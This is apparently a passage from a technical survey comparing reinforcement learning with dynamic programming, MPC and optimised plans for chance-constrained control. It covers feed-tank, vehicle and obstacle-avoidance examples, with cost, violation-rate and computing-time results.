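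| Dynamic programming | Transition probabilities, or a simulator to estimate them | Any distribution, independent over time | State at every step | Two or three | Lowest cost within the joint limit, on the grid |
| Reinforcement learning | Simulator or real runs | Samples | State at every step, for feedback | Many | Usually none before testing |
| Learning with a backup policy | Real or simulated runs, and an estimate of the backup's risk | Samples | State at every step | Many | Bound on the discounted risk during training |

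None of these guarantees rules out a violation in a particular run, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the usual limit on an expected cost does not either.

Computing time matters too. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that solvers for nonlinear MPC often have no upper limit on their running time, which is a serious concern on embedded processors. A trained policy needs very little time per decision, but training usually takes a very large number of samples, even for small problems.

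### Plans and feedback on the feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki compared their learned controllers with the plan that Li and colleagues computed from the linear level equation and the Gaussian inflows. They trained each type of controller ten times and used 1,000 test runs to estimate each trained controller's risk and its total squared deviation from the target outflow. The table shows the squared deviation. For the learned controllers, it is the mean over the ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

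| Controller | Cost at δ = 0.2 | Cost at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, open-loop | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed-loop | 0.00758 (0.00190) | 0.02 (0.00484) |
| Learned, open-loop | 0.0104 (0.000302) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

The learned closed-loop controller has a 38% lower cost than the optimised plan at δ = 0.2 and a 59% lower cost at δ = 0.1. But it differs from that plan both in being learned and in reacting to the measured level. The two open-loop controllers differ only in how the designer found the outflows, so comparing them is the fairer test of learning against optimisation.

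At δ = 0.1, the learned open-loop plans had a 29% higher cost than the optimised one. The restriction to 21 outflow values explains only part of this difference. Geibel and Wysotzki point to the large state space, which includes all past outflows. At their safest, the learned plans stayed within the limits with an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.999 for the optimised plan.

At δ = 0.2 the learned plans have the lower cost, 0.0104 against 0.0123, but the inflow data show that no open-loop plan can meet the constraint at so low a cost. Keeping the sum of the risks at the two critical steps, 4 and 14, at or below 20% already requires a cost of at least 0.0108. With the 21 permitted outflows, a plan with about the same cost as the learned ones has a true risk of at least 21%. A test of 1,000 runs can easily miss a breach this small, because the standard error at a risk of 20% is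 1.3 percentage points.

Feedback has a much larger effect. At δ = 0.1 it cuts the cost of the learned controller to about a third (from 0.0622 to 0.02), and it does the same for a controller computed from the model. The rule from the section on linear models, which passes half of each inflow error on to the next outflow, has a cost of about 0.012 at a risk of about 8%. This is lower than the cost of the learned closed-loop controller, although the rule has only one feedback weight. However, the rule uses the latest inflow, whereas the learned controller observed only the time and the level.

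Classical control of such a plant can also be closed-loop. Geibel and Wysotzki mention that re-planning from each new state would turn the optimised plan into a closed-loop controller, but they leave this out of their comparison. In *A Multistage Stochastic Programming Approach in Real-Time Process Control*, Garrido applies re-planning to a distillation process with a feed tank. The planner lets later decisions depend on how the random inflows turn out, to avoid overly cautious corrections.

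The spread between training runs matters to a designer who trains only once. For the closed-loop controller at δ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the mean, so one run might give a cost of 0.015 and another 0.025. Both would be well below the cost of the optimised open-loop plan.

Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a learning algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch (1999), which treats risk as variability in the total cost. A parameter makes the learner more cautious or more daring, but it made no difference on the tank. Holding the outflow at 0.8 gives a cost of zero in every run, so this policy has the best average and worst-case cost, with no variance. It also breaks the level limits in about 43% of runs, and reducing the variability of the cost cannot prevent this because breaking the limits adds nothing to the cost.

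On the harder version of the tank, with concentration limits and two-peaked noise, the lowest risk that the learned closed-loop controller reached was 0.062, so it could meet δ = 0.1 but not δ = 0.05. The learner can therefore handle a problem outside the assumptions of the linear Gaussian method. There is no classical result for this version, however, so it is unclear whether 0.062 is close to the best possible risk or reflects imperfect training or missing measurements. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that adding the inflow rates, the inflow concentrations or past values to the state would lower the risk.

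### Dynamic programming and a neural network policy

Schmid and colleagues compared dynamic programming with reinforcement learning in the four vehicle environments described earlier. Both methods minimised the cost of safe runs only, with a required success rate of 60%. The reinforcement learning method used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

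This learner gets very little information from the constraint, because it earns the reward λ only at the end of a run, and only if the vehicle has reached the target. Schmid and colleagues therefore split the training into three stages. They first set λ high and started the vehicle from random positions, so that it would often reach the target. Next they trained from the real starting point. Finally they adjusted λ until the success rate was about 60%.

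The table gives the average cost of a safe run. The success rates are calculated from the published costs. The average cost over all runs is a weighted average of the mean costs of safe and unsafe runs, and the weight on the safe runs is the success rate.

| Environment | Cost, dynamic programming | Cost, learned | Success rate, dynamic programming | Success rate, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 | 61% | 63% |
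| Simple-Slit | 14.31 | 16.30 | 61% | 64% |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 | 57% | 63% |
| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 | 62% | 66% |

The learned policies had 14% higher costs in Simple-Slit and Zigzag and 32% higher costs in Balls. They were also slightly safer than necessary, which explains some of the extra cost. In Simple-Slit, Schmid and colleagues' results for different values of λ suggest that each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.12 to the cost. The learned policy's two or three extra points would then account for only about 0.3 of the 2.0 difference.

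The main reason in that environment is that the learned policy never used the gap in the obstacle and took the long way round instead. This is a local optimum, so small changes to the policy do not improve it. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the cause is their training procedure, which starts from a very safe policy and only then looks for lower costs. In these three environments, the learned policies did no better on safe runs than dynamic programming under the standard objective, which counts the cost of all runs. Errors in learning cancelled the benefit of the revised objective.

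In Simple, the minimized objective was 6% lower with the learned policy than with dynamic programming, which finds the optimum only for its grid. The grid controller could choose from just 50 randomly drawn pairs of speed and heading, while the neural network could select any pair in the permitted range.

Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ, while learning took between 91 minutes in Zigzag and 132 minutes in Simple-Slit. Searching over 20 values of λ would take about half an hour, which is still much faster than learning.

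The dynamic programming solution did not need a formula for the transition probabilities. Schmid and colleagues simulated 500 transitions for each of the 50 actions and used the same 25,000 samples at every position, because the vehicle moves in the same way everywhere. This saved a great deal of simulation compared with the learner, which had no such shortcut and, in its last stage, used 1,000 simulated runs of up to 15 steps for each update of λ.

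The state space here has only three variables, which strongly favours dynamic programming. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, adding a variable with 50 cells would raise the time for each λ to between 67 and 92 minutes, and adding a second would raise it to two or three days. Learning does not require a grid, so its computing time need not grow this way. Schmid and colleagues point to high-dimensional problems that others have solved with reinforcement learning, but they did not test one themselves.

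### Computing the controller in advance

Cordiano and colleagues studied the joint constraint over an infinite horizon and compared a learned value function with MPC. Their vehicle moves 0.8 units per step and must reach the origin by going around a rectangular obstacle, with δ = 0.1. The designer knows the equations of motion, and the learning algorithm uses them to calculate the expected cost of each action from 400 sampled disturbances. A neural network estimates the results for states between the training points. Both controllers use the same model, so the comparison doesn't test learning without one. The value-function controller does most of its computing before the run, while MPC does most of its computing during the run.

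The MPC controller planned six steps ahead and required each plan to avoid the obstacle for 25 sampled disturbance sequences. Both controllers started from the same point above the obstacle and completed 200 simulated runs of about 30 steps.

| Result | Learned value function | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Average discounted cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Runs with a violation | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average computing time per step | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

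The learned controller did better on all three measures. With 9 violations in 200 runs, the 95% upper bound on its risk is just under 8%, so it passes the test for δ = 0.1 from this starting point. The computing time excludes training, which happens before the run.

However, the MPC controller had little chance of meeting the limit. The problem is not convex, but even if it were, scenario theory would only bound a plan's average violation probability at 6/26, or 23%, with six decisions and 25 samples. Cordiano and colleagues acknowledge that 25 samples are too few. More samples would have made each plan slower to compute, and the solver already reached its 10-second time limit at some steps near the obstacle. It then returned the plan it had, which might be far from the best. Six steps were also too few to plan the whole route, so the researchers first sent the vehicle to an intermediate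 point beside the obstacle.

Cordiano and colleagues attribute the learned controller's lower cost to its behaviour after a violation, when it ignores the constraint and takes the shortest route. This can explain only a small part of the difference of 144, because only 4.5% of runs had a violation. Even if the cost of each of these runs fell by the full 672, the average would fall by about 30. The solver's time limit and the intermediate target are more likely causes.

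The result also depends on the starting point. Cordiano and colleagues tested the learned controller from 185 positions, with 500 runs each. The observed violation rate was at most 10% from 168 positions, between 10% and 20% from 11, and above 20% from the other 6, reaching 71% in the worst case. They attribute the high rates to errors in the neural network or too few training points near the obstacle. A proof that the exact solution satisfies the constraint does not cover these errors, so a designer would need to test every region where the vehicle might start.

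In *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025) reduce the MPC planner's horizon to a single step and use reinforcement learning to estimate later costs. A control barrier condition compensates for the short horizon, and the learner also adjusts how strict this condition is. The designer must know the dynamics and have samples of the disturbances.

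The test used a linear system with two state variables and Gaussian noise, in runs of 30 steps. It compared ten learned controllers, each trained for 1,000 runs, with a conventional controller that planned 12 steps ahead, which was long enough to reach the lowest cost. Both methods used 32 disturbance samples per plan. Their costs were very similar and their violation rates were about 0.1% or less, but the conventional controller needed almost a hundred times as much computing time.

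The violation rate during training was also about 0.09%. The learner had the model and the barrier condition throughout, so it did not have to violate the constraints to learn them. Violations still carried a penalty, which helped the learner adjust the barrier condition.

The shorter horizon also reduces the number of samples a guarantee requires. Airaldi and colleagues divide the allowed risk equally among the steps of the run. For a 30-step run with δ = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, a one-step plan with two actions needs about 9,500 samples, and a 12-step plan about 22,700. The experiment's 32 samples are far too few for either guarantee, so the low violation rates were observed on this system but are not guaranteed.

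### Which method suits which problem

If the dynamics are close to linear and the designer has a reasonable model of the disturbances, the model-based methods are hard to improve on. On the simple tank, a short calculation gives a feedback rule with a lower cost than the learned one, and the designer can see why it is safe. Learning would be worth trying if the linear model turned out to be poor, but only after adding feedback to any fixed plan, which is likely to improve the result much more than changing the algorithm.

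Dynamic programming is the natural choice for nonlinear dynamics with two or three state variables, particularly if there are several routes to the goal. It compares all the routes, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm may converge to the first one that works. The designer needs a simulator or transition probabilities, and should check the result on the continuous system because approximating the state space with a grid introduces errors.

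Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive as the number of variables grows, if a simulator can produce runs quickly. Because results vary between training runs, the designer should train several policies and then test the chosen one on new runs. When each run on a real plant takes a day, a very small δ can rule out learning there, because confirming the limit without a model would require too many test runs.

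When the controller has milliseconds to choose an action, a learned policy or value function has a clear advantage over solving a long planning problem. It is less suitable if the task changes often, because a network trained for the old obstacle needs retraining, while an MPC controller can account for a new obstacle in its next plan. A change in δ alone can be easier to handle. Cordiano and colleagues' network takes the multiplier λ as an input, so for a new δ the designer only has to find a new λ, as long as that λ lies within the range used in training.

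Learning on a real system without a good simulator first requires a way to collect data safely. An existing controller with a known safety record can serve as a backup policy while the learner looks for improvements. If no such controller exists and a violation would do serious harm, a cautious model-based plan is the better starting point, even if its cost is high.

For the tank with concentration limits, the designer has the equations, but the dynamics are nonlinear, the feed has a hidden shift, and there are too many variables for a fine grid. A learned controller is a reasonable choice, and the equations provide the simulator. Measuring the incoming concentrations may help more than a better learning algorithm, because the measurements show which of the two feeds the plant is receiving. The designer could also use a controller that plans with sampled disturbances and re-plans at every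 step. Running both controllers on the same simulated feeds would provide the comparison that the published experiment lacks.
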